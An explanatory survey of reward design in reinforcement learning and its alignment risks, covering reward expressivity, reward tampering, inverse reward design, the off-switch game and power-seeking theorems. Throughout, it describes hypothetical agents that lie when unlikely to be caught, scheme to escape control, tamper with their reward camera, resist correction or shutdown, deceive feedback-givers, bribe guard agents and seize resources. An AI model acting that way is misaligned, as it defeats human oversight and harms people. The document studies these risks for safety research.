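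Now suppose the taxi tosses a fair coin and waits if it lands tails. Taking the careful route on heads earns 2 on average and stays within the allowance. Taking the fast route on heads earns 5 on average and uses exactly the allowance, so the fast route is now better. Mixing each route with the same third option has reversed their order, which violates independence. The ranking also violates continuity. Waiting ranks between the careful and the fast route, but every gamble between those two routes exceeds the allowance and so ranks below waiting, however small the chance of the fast route.

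The designer's favourite plan is to drive fast half the time and wait the other half. If the reward is for single trips, the plan's expected reward is the average of the rewards for driving fast and waiting. The plan can therefore be optimal only if both earn the same reward and no other option earns more. But then driving fast on every trip is also optimal, and it breaks the limit every time. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment requires every optimal policy to be acceptable, so no single-trip reward that makes the designer's plan optimal is outer aligned.

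### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a reward function can express. In the paper, a designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing a reward function. Alice might specify a set of acceptable policies, or rank policies from better to worse, leaving some pairs unranked. Or she might rank *trajectories*, the particular sequences of states and actions, for example by asking Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or at least a halfway point within twenty. For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues found cases that no Markov reward can express.

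One of their examples is to move always in the same direction on a grid, when the state records only the agent's position. Any of the four directions will do, as long as the agent sticks to it. A smaller version with two rooms shows what goes wrong. Suppose the agent alternates between the rooms whatever it does, and turns left or right in each. Alice accepts "always left" and "always right" but neither of the mixed policies. Let x be the total discounted reward that the agent's choice in the first room brings, and y the total from its choice in the second. Then

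(x_left + y_left) + (x_right + y_right) = (x_left + y_right) + (x_right + y_left)

The returns of the two acceptable policies are on the left, and those of the two unacceptable ones are on the right. Since the sums are equal, the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. If Alice makes both acceptable policies optimal, she makes all four optimal.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the policies in each set became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a known, finite environment, and returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

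But the algorithm works only if the environment is known. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments while no single reward function expresses it in all of them. Alice may therefore be unable to choose a reward that expresses her task if she is unsure which environment Bob will face, as designers of real-world agents always are to some extent.

### What a larger state repairs

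In the two-room case, Alice can't reward the behaviour she wants because the state doesn't record which way the agent turned last time. If she adds that fact to the state, she can reward every turn that matches the previous one, and the agent does best by picking a direction and keeping to it. Bowling and colleagues trace the original problem to the fifth axiom. Alice wants a left turn after a left turn and a right turn after a right turn, but the axiom allows an earlier step only to weaken a preference between two continuations, not to reverse it.

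A designer who dislikes risk faces the same problem. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a first reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer values a high average total but subtracts a penalty for variance. If the two possible first rewards are equally likely and the penalty is more than twice the variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. The agent can follow this policy only if its state includes the first reward.

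At the extreme, the state could contain the whole history. The first four axioms then suffice, because the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step changes the worth of the history so far. But with ten possible combinations of observation and action at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, and neither the designer nor the agent could learn much about each one separately. A *reward machine* instead keeps a small memory and switches between reward functions according to what has happened. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, including this one. They concluded that none is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

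More memory doesn't help if a goal breaks independence or continuity. The taxi's designer could record the energy used so far and penalise actual overruns, but that is a different goal from limiting the average. Some researchers would instead replace the single number with a reward that has several components. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) argued for this in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a reply to Silver and his co-authors. As Bowling and colleagues note, such rewards can express more than a single number can, but only by giving up at least one of the axioms.

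These results damage the view less than they may seem to. A designer who would accept one particular policy can nearly always express it, by giving a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. So if an acceptable policy depends only on the state, some reward function makes the agent follow it in every state it reaches. But to write that function, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every situation, which is what the superintelligent agent was meant to work out.

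### Punishing lies and punishing detection

Without a full list of right actions, the designer has to reward something observable. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, thinks this leads to a fault in almost every reward function in the literature. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. If a designer tries to make an agent honest by subtracting reward for lying, the agent loses reward only when the grader notices the lie. An unnoticed lie may increase its reward, so punishing lies gives the agent the same signal as punishing it for getting caught.

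If an agent gains g from a lie and loses P when caught, its optimal policy is to lie whenever the chance of being caught is below g/P. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 100, the threshold is 1 per cent. A weak agent that can't tell safe lies from risky ones, and is caught 5 per cent of the time on average, gets the most reward by never lying. A superintelligent agent could recognise when the chance is below 1 per cent and lie only then. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.1 per cent but doesn't remove it.

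Byrnes's own argument is about how training changes an agent's motives. The agent sometimes breaks a rule unnoticed, at first in minor and deniable ways, and the reward reinforces this. Over time it comes to treat undetected rule-breaking as good in general. Byrnes expects it to end up *scheming*, meaning that it acts cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control or do something far worse. The argument is mainly about future AI that works like the human brain, but he thinks it applies equally to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than from their earlier training on text.

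Stopping training early would leave the agent's motives less closely fitted to the reward and its loopholes. Byrnes thinks this can help, but that the simplest version is too crude. He also thinks stopping early introduces new problems, such as motives that depend on the order in which the agent happened to learn things.

Byrnes sees more promise in human social instincts. Most people would refuse to destroy an inhabited planet in exchange for a cup of bubble tea, even if nobody would find out. Byrnes thinks this is because the brain's reward function responds to what a person thinks as well as to what happens. People feel pride when they imagine a friend's approval, and they feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering. He compares this to fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes, but believing that one is nearby is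 unpleasant too.

An artificial version would need a reward function that reads the agent's internal states. Byrnes calls for a field of research on reward functions that would not produce ruthless, power-seeking agents, and says he doesn't have all the answers. Human instincts show only that a reward system can produce some concern for others in beings of human ability, and many humans lie when they expect to get away with it. An agent might also learn to think in ways that the reward function doesn't detect.

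### Correcting the reward as problems appear

Silver and Sutton expect trial and error to correct misaligned rewards in many cases, and don't claim that anyone will get the reward right at the first attempt. Trial and error works well for ordinary mistakes. The bicycle that rode in circles did no harm and the fault was obvious, so Randløv and Alstrøm could change the reward. If a health assistant recommended too much exercise, its user would soon complain.

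But this kind of correction works only if people notice the problem. Users can't complain about a lie they believe, and if the lie pleases them, their feedback will strengthen it. The correction also has to come in time. Byrnes points out that updating the agent is useless if it has already sent a copy of itself elsewhere or edited its own reward function. Silver and Sutton concede that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene. They hope that the slowness of physical experiments, such as drug trials, will act as a brake, but it does little to slow an agent that acts through computers.

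How the agent responds to correction also depends on what it is maximising. If it maximises the current lower-level reward over a long horizon, a correction usually lowers its return as measured by that reward, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Silver and Sutton mention another reading, in which human feedback is the agent's single overall reward and the measured signals only help it earn more. Such an agent has no reason to defend any particular use of heart rate or exam results. But feedback is then a fixed reward function like any other, and the agent's best plan might be to deceive the people who give feedback or take control of what they report.

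## The view that an optimal agent would take control of its reward

To produce a reward, a sensor takes a reading or a person presses a key, a program turns the result into a number, and the agent's computer stores it. An agent can increase its reward by doing the work that the reward is meant to measure, or by changing any part of this process, which is called *reward tampering*. Several researchers argue that a sufficiently capable agent would tamper even if its designer had measured exactly the right thing. If they are right, better measurements of the kind Silver and Sutton propose would not be enough to prevent tampering.

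### AIXI

In the earlier examples, the designer could work out the optimal policy because the environment was small and fully known. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the subject of his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, is the theoretical ideal of a reward maximiser that starts without such knowledge. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and discards those that contradict what it has seen. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. Write h for the history of actions and observations so far, and r for the reward, which arrives as part of each observation o. AIXI takes the action a that achieves the maximum in

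V(h) = maxₐ Σₒ ξ(o | h, a) [ r + V(h, a, o) ]

Here ξ(o | h, a) is the probability that the weighted programs assign to o coming next. For each action, the agent takes the next reward plus the value of the resulting longer history, and averages this over the possible observations. It then picks the action with the highest average. This is the Bellman equation again, with a history in place of a state and a weighted mixture of programs in place of a known environment. The sum stops after a fixed number of steps, the agent's planning horizon.

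No computer can run AIXI, but it shows what perfect learning and planning would do with a reward signal. In its formula, r is whatever number arrives, with no separate term for what the designer meant by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, as the wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* likewise holds that AIXI would eventually abandon its task to hijack its reward, and proposes a boxed agent with short episodes instead.

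### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) placed an imaginary device between an AIXI-like agent and the world. This *delusion box* receives each observation from the world, applies a program chosen by the agent, and passes the result to the agent. At first it leaves the observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use it.

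| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward that arrives | Yes, to set its reward to the maximum of 1 |
| Goal seeker | Early success at a goal, which its observations define | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to replace the world with a predictable sequence |
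| Knowledge seeker | The number of hypotheses about the world that it rules out | Not consistently, because observations it writes itself teach it little |

For the reinforcement learner, they compared the two options in terms of average reward per step. Let P be the probability the agent gives to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Trying to use the box earns at least P, since it brings 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Leaving it alone earns at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if every world without a box would provide full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

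P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work switches by the time P reaches two-thirds. If it expects 0.9 of the maximum, it switches by the time P reaches about 0.91. Higher rewards for honest work can delay the switch, but the agent will still switch if P is high enough.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the special case they analysed, the agent either keeps its code or turns into a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. An agent that can set its own reward to 1 then only needs to preserve its code, so its optimal policy is the same as that of an agent built purely to survive. This counts against the idea that control of its reward would make an agent harmless. Ring and Orseau note that, unlike an addict in a stupor, it would still be able to reason and receive information from the world, and it would have a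 motive to remove threats.

Ring and Orseau suggest that the knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. But an agent that wants to learn as much as possible has no particular reason to avoid harming people. They describe most of their results as statements with supporting arguments rather than theorems, and they assume the agent has already explored enough to consider a delusion box likely. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne later tried to show why a capable agent would discover that it can intervene in its reward.

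### The box and the camera

Their paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) starts with a thought experiment that removes the problem of choosing a good reward. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. The agent still needs a physical link to the box. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes the link as a camera that films the display and a program that reads the digits and passes them to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience which actions raise the number.

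Two hypotheses about the source of reward fit that experience. On the *distal* hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box, and on the *proximal* hypothesis, it equals the number the camera records. If nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses account for every past reward, and further ordinary readings would not distinguish them. The agent's best plan depends on which hypothesis is true: it should improve the world if the distal one is, and control what the camera records if the proximal one is.

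The agent can test the distal hypothesis by writing a different number on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the designers connected the reward to the camera. This rules out the distal hypothesis, and the agent goes on to maximise the number at the camera.

Whether this test is worth its cost depends on how many steps the agent has left. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 per step, control of the camera would earn 1, and the test costs the agent one step of honest reward. Let p be the probability it gives to the proximal hypothesis and T the number of steps left. If we ignore the time and risk involved in gaining control, the test brings an expected gain of 0.4pT and costs 0.6, so it pays when

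T > 1.5/p

At p = 1 per cent, 150 remaining steps are enough, but at one in a billion the agent needs 1.5 billion. Cohen gives a similar case in which testing would be pointless because one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards.

An agent that already knew how its environment worked would not need the test, because it would know that its reward depends on the camera image. The hypotheses and the experiment explain how an agent could learn this. If "maximising reward" means maximising a function of the true state of the world, covering the lens gains nothing, but if it means maximising the number the agent receives, covering the lens can be part of the optimal policy. Engineers can define the first kind of reward on paper, but a reinforcement learner in the real world receives the second.

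### Why the agent would want to secure the camera

An agent that wanted a high number for only one afternoon could stick a "1" to the camera lens. A long-term planner would also have to consider anything that might remove the "1". In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter give asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as examples. They argue that more energy can always reduce such risks further, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, including what they need to grow food.

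In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen considers an agent that could use more energy to raise its chance of getting maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The agent does so, even for this tiny improvement, because nothing in its objective counts against using the energy. A person would eventually prefer to use the energy for something else.

The interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't take the easier option of overwriting its own memory with high rewards. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch it off, so the high rewards would soon end. For the same reason, he doubts that a somewhat weaker agent would tamper visibly on a small scale. Tampering increases the agent's reward in the long run only if people can no longer undo it. If he is right, we can learn little about an agent that expects to become more powerful from its good behaviour under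 supervision.

Developers might use other capable agents to guard the first one. Cohen thinks a much more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for its guards too, and that they would have no reason to refuse. This argument assumes that the guards also maximise the reward they receive. A guard with some other objective might have no reason to accept.

### The assumptions and their weak points

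Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The table lists each assumption in plain terms, with a case where it could fail.

| | Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do | A narrow task that requires no new hypotheses |
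| 2 | It weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | An agent that stays close to imitating people |
| 3 | It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis | A chess program that has only ever encountered chess |
| 4 | It can test the hypotheses cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5 | With enough kinds of action, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
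| 6 | It can beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win | An agent that is barely more capable than people |

Cohen then considers a future in which at least ten groups run very advanced long-term agents without trying to avoid these assumptions. He gives a 10 per cent chance that every such agent would happen to violate at least one of them, and calls this figure optimistic. Combining it with his estimates for laws and other safeguards, he arrives at a probability of at least 39 per cent that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The argument doesn't depend on these estimates, which are personal judgements.

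Assumption 3 seems to be one of the weakest. Cohen grants that a chess program would probably violate it. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the proximal hypothesis, which also has to describe the Earth, a computer on it, and a memory cell that records who won. If that description took 100 extra bits, AIXI's weighting would make the proximal hypothesis about 10³⁰ times less likely, and by the calculation above the agent would need about 2 × 10³⁰ remaining steps to justify a test. But an agent that does useful work in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal hypothesis takes few extra bits to describe. With a gap of 20 bits, about 1.6 million steps would be enough. Over a long enough future, only an enormous bias against the proximal hypothesis would keep the agent from testing it.

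Designers might try to create such a bias by showing the camera false numbers during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen points out that a slightly different proximal hypothesis would still fit the data, namely that reward equals the number the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He leaves open whether many such additions could make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it.

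Assumption 2 can also fail, since Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates it. He doesn't expect developers to build one by accident, because an agent that makes poor decisions about what to learn will usually be less competent. Assumption 4 could fail if the agent plans only a short way ahead, because even a brief test might then not be worthwhile. Assumptions 5 and 6 are about power over people. Cohen accepts that taking over the world looks hard and doesn't expect an AI with only human-level ability to manage it, but a superintelligent agent is by definition far more capable than humans.

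A further premise is that the agent's goal is the reward itself. Cohen's essay defends this with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to find out what raises the score and then do it, which he regards as deliberately maximising reward. People learn new games this way too, but most wouldn't count a hacked score as a win, because they treat the score as evidence of how well they are playing, and a hacked score isn't evidence of that. An agent that treated its score the same way could do just as well in every game played honestly, without wanting to take control of the score. Cohen replies that people have innate desires that don't come from reward, whereas a pure reinforcement learner has none. The premise holds for AIXI, which is defined to maximise the reward signal it receives. For other agents it depends on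 the design, and there are several proposals for building agents with a different goal.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

If the warehouse robot's reward function is an editable file on its computer that gives 1 for each fresh parcel, the robot could change the file to give 100 at every step. If it maximises whatever the file will give in future, it should make the change. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a design principle that avoids this, called current-RF optimisation ("RF" stands for reward function). The agent scores possible futures with the reward function it has now.

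Let Rₖ be the reward function in force at step k and sₖ the state at that step. An ordinary agent counts Rₖ(sₖ) for each future step k. An agent of the new kind planning at step t counts Rₜ(sₖ) instead. The robot can foresee that after the edit it would have no reason to carry parcels. The current file assigns no reward to a future without deliveries, so the robot does not edit it.

This removes the incentive to change the reward function, but an agent can also tamper with the function's input. Suppose the file counts parcels in a camera image. The robot can hold a photograph of a full loading bay in front of the lens, and the unedited file will give it the highest score. Cohen raises this objection in his essay, where he expects a capable current-RF agent to gain power, perhaps by creating other agents, and ensure it receives the best-scoring observations. He also thinks that an agent that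 plans with a model of the world would rarely try to edit its reward function. If its model doesn't include the function as something its actions can change, its plans will never include such an edit.

To stop the agent from faking inputs, the designer can define the reward on the agent's model of the world rather than on its observations. The robot would then predict that the photograph leaves the real bay as empty as before, so it would expect to gain nothing from it. Bill Hibbard proposed utility functions of this kind. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls them the natural way to avoid such self-deception, but accepts that they require an accurate model. It adds that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems first, since it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

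Besides making the model accurate, the designer has to tell the agent which part of it represents a parcel in the bay. That is easy if the designer wrote the model, but nobody can write an accurate model of the whole world by hand. It is much harder if the agent learned the model and represents the world in terms that nobody chose. Cohen therefore thinks that Everitt and his co-authors' solution to faked inputs works only when the agent's environment is known in advance.

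Like any agent that maximises its current reward over a long horizon, the robot still has a reason to resist a designer who wants to correct the file. One solution is to have the robot plan as if the file will never change, so that it neither invites nor resists a correction. But it may then start long projects that it will drop after the next correction. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* warns that an agent that learns its reward from people while it acts can also manipulate them and so change what it learns.

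### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer could have the agent infer the true reward from the choice of stated reward, instead of protecting the stated reward from the agent. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed a method for this. The agent is told which environment the designer had in mind and assumes that the stated reward is a good choice for that environment. In an unfamiliar environment, it treats the stated reward only as evidence about the true one.

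In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't cover lava. A robot that takes her function literally may drive into any lava it comes across. The inverse-design agent reasons that a large penalty for lava wouldn't have changed the robot's behaviour in any place she considered, so the missing penalty is no evidence about whether lava is safe.

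The method expresses this with probabilities. For each candidate true reward, let U be the expected true reward of the behaviour that Alice's stated function produces in the environment she planned for. The probability that she would state that function is then proportional to

exp(b × U)

where b measures how good the agent assumes Alice to be at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate, given what she stated. To do so, the agent has to work out how well other functions she could have stated would have performed, which is expensive because each one requires solving another planning problem.

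Uncertainty about the value of lava doesn't by itself make the agent avoid it. Suppose all lava squares have the same value, and the agent considers −5, 0 and 5 equally likely. A direct route to the target earns 10 plus the value of the two lava squares it crosses, and a detour over dirt earns 8. The direct route is worth 0, 10 or 20, with an average of 10, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their agent choose the plan with the best worst case. The worst case is 0 for the direct route and 8 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour.

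They tested this in small grid worlds. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector. Each kind of terrain produced a noisy reading of 50 numbers, and Alice's reward was fitted to samples of grass, dirt and target only. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map was 5 per cent lava. The inverse-design agent largely avoided the lava, though nobody had told it about lava. It did worse when a program first sorted each square into one of the three familiar types and Alice's reward depended on the result. The agent then had to use behaviour planned on the sorted map to infer a reward based on the raw readings, which made it harder to tell where the reward was uncertain.

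The method also handled a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but not of lava, which one classified as grass and the other as the target. An agent that took the reward literally could follow the misleading sensor. The inverse-design agent treated both sensors as equally likely to be the one Alice meant, so it went to a target that both identified.

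Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. A worst-case planner's choice also depends on the baseline of each candidate reward, because adding a constant to one candidate can change which plan looks safest. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The method can't be expected to work if no candidate is close to the true reward, and the candidates in these experiments were simple weighted sums of features.

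### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell had already proposed a more interactive version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about it from what the person does and says. Forging a message of approval would gain the robot no reward, because the message is only evidence about the reward function.

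The same researchers examined shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A simplified example shows why an uncertain robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot believes its plan is worth 10 to the person with probability q and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 20q − 10, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also wait and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 10q, because the person stops every bad plan. With q = 0.6, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6. The robot's own objective therefore gives it a reason to leave the person in control of the off switch.

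People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 10(q − e). That is better than acting only when

q < 1 − e

If the person overseeing the robot makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, the robot stops deferring once it is more than 90 per cent sure that its plan is good. A superintelligent agent will pass this point for more and more plans as it learns what people want. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it gains nothing by consulting them. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

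Defenders can reply that this is harmless if the agent has learned the right reward. A person who switches off a robot that is about to do something good has made a mistake, and both would be better off if the robot carried on. But this reply depends on the rules the agent uses to interpret human behaviour, which the designer also has to supply. According to Cohen's essay, the 2022 argument also covers agents that learn their goal from people's choices. The agent learns of those choices through some physical channel and may conclude that its goal is simply to control that channel. A designer could rule this out by specifying in advance how the evidence relates to the person's real wishes, but only with a reliable description of both.

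Errors in those rules would also weaken the off switch as a safeguard. Suppose none of the reward functions the robot considers penalises lava. Each time a person stops it at the edge of the lava, it can't conclude that lava is bad, so it has to attribute the intervention to human error. Its estimate of e rises, and by the rule above it then needs less confidence to stop deferring.

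## The view that almost any outcome-based reward is dangerous at the optimum

The arguments about tampering depend on a reward signal that the agent can reach. Some researchers think that even if the agent couldn't reach it, and designers rewarded only real results in the world, the best long-run plan would still be dangerous for almost any result they chose. Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that had to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and turned the planet and everyone on it into computers. The goal is harmless in itself, but computers help with proofs, just as energy, money and staying switched on help with almost any goal.

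The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats this as a general tendency, now known as *instrumental convergence*. Sceptics reply that its proponents are projecting human ambitions onto machines. Several researchers have tried to settle the question with theorems, but these make quite different assumptions about how designers choose rewards.

### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Imagine drawing a reward function R at random from some range of possibilities. If V(s) is the value of state s under the optimal policy for R, then

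POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the random draws. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front converts the remaining total into a figure per step.

Suppose the warehouse robot is at a junction where it can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor that leads to the store and the bay, and then stay in either room. Let the reward in each place be an independent random number between 0 and 1. The off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. The corridor has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two, because the robot can choose the better room. If the corridor led to ten rooms, its POWER would be 10/11.

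These figures depend on the range of rewards. If every reward function in the range gave reward only for being off, the off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore also take one reward function at a time and shuffle which states get which rewards. Suppose the off state, the store and the bay give rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. A patient robot, which maximises its average reward per step, ends up wherever the 3 is. Of the six arrangements, two put the 3 on the off state and four put it in one of the rooms.

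The argument works for any numbers. If a reward function makes switching off strictly best, swapping the rewards of the off state and the store gives the store the highest reward, so the robot should enter the corridor. Every arrangement that favours switching off is therefore paired with one that favours the corridor. Arrangements with the highest reward in the bay favour the corridor both before and after the swap, so more arrangements favour the corridor than switching off. With 100 rooms and one highest reward, 100 out of every 101 arrangements favour the corridor.

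Turner and colleagues prove a more general result about patient agents in finite environments. Suppose an agent can reach several states where it could stay for ever. For any reward function, at least half of the ways to rearrange its rewards among the states, excluding ties, make it optimal to end up somewhere other than a given one of those states. Shutdown is usually such a state, and the agent can't reach any other state from it, so patient optimal agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions over the game's states make it optimal for a patient player to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

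The tendency depends on the agent's horizon. At γ = 0, the robot compares only the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor. With independent random rewards, it switches itself off half the time.

### What the count leaves out

Nobody would write most shuffled reward functions. A designer who gives the off state a very high reward gets a robot that switches itself off, no matter how many other arrangements of the same rewards would have kept it running. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others. Their theorem holds for the full set of arrangements of every reward function, but we can't use it to tell whether a particular function would keep the robot running.

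The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. In his view, the theorem shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Choosing a good reward may be hard, but that claim needs a separate argument. He also cites Dmitri Gallow's result that, if we assume little about the designers, only a few tendencies follow, such as preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

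Keeping options open isn't always harmful either. Turner and colleagues point out that it gives a robot a reason not to break a vase. They also describe an environment where seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions, which can happen because POWER is an average and a few very high values can raise it. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also have no formal account of when seeking POWER would take power away from people.

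The proofs also assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment and follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to agents with partial information and learned policies. Turner later came to doubt that studying optimal policies was a good approach.

Thorstad thinks the theorems also fail to show how far an agent would go. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that a superintelligent agent might understand that disempowering humanity is wrong. At the optimum, this understanding would make no difference unless the reward function gave the agent a reason to act on it. The bank example is harder to answer, because a reward function that covered everything Thorstad cares about could make robbery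 a bad plan. The danger is greatest when the reward function covers only some of those things.

### Leaving out something people value

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled this case in *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020). In their model, a person cares about many attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for shared resources, so they can't all increase indefinitely. Each also has a lowest possible level. A robot's reward depends on only some of the attributes.

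For example, a robot on a farm might divide 100 units of water a day between the crops and a river. If the crops get x units and the river gets y, the result is worth x × y to people. The robot's reward depends only on the crops, which get 10 units at first.

| Crops | River | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | about 10 |

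At first the robot does exactly what the farmer wants, and the worth to people almost triples. Past an even split, the robot's reward keeps rising but the worth to people falls. The robot stops only when the river reaches its minimum, because until then it can raise its reward by diverting a little more water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this reasoning to show that if the optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

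This need not be a bad result. If people cared only about the total, x + y, they would lose nothing when the river ran dry. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem therefore requires that, for every level of worth, the possible states people would rate above it form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each extra unit for the crops is then worth less and less. If the condition holds, the robot ends up at or below any given level of worth, however low, when an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough.

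On the farm, leaving out the river does much more damage than weighting it badly. A robot that maximised x² × y would give the crops about 67 units and the river 33. The result would be worth about 2,222, or 89 per cent of the best possible. This suggests that designers should at least include everything that matters, even if they can't weight it precisely, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the full list is too long to write down.

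They considered making the robot keep every omitted attribute at its present level. This prevents harm to those attributes, but on this farm it also prevents any improvement, because the crops and the river already use all the water. They also let the person revise the reward at regular intervals. In the worst case, the person should switch the robot off immediately, because even a brief run could trade an enormous loss in an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. Small changes do improve matters if the robot never reduces an omitted attribute needlessly and the reward covers the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good. The farmer could reward crops until the water was split evenly between the crops and the river, but would then have to change the reward.

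*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an incomplete objective is dangerous only if the agent can exploit what it omits, which depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. A chess program's reward ignores rivers, but the program can't divert one because it can only move pieces. A superintelligent agent with access to the real economy could make many more trade-offs, including some its designers hadn't thought of.

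### Two ways of knowing nothing

A designer who knows that the reward is incomplete can add to it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much the designer would have to specify to make the optimum safe. Earlier work on means and ends by Marklund and colleagues covered one kind of error in one small environment, while this paper covers any fixed reward for outcomes, under certain assumptions about what people want.

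An outcome in this model can be a whole history, such as everything a coding agent will ever observe. Each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer chooses the proxy reward, and the agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. One follows an *uninformed policy*, such as an untrained neural network with random settings, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. If it controlled a humanoid robot, the robot would probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. The other agent is highly capable but maximises an *uninformed reward*, such as the output of a reward model that has never received human feedback. It could rearrange the world to produce whatever images happened to score highly, and may destroy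 almost everything of value in the process.

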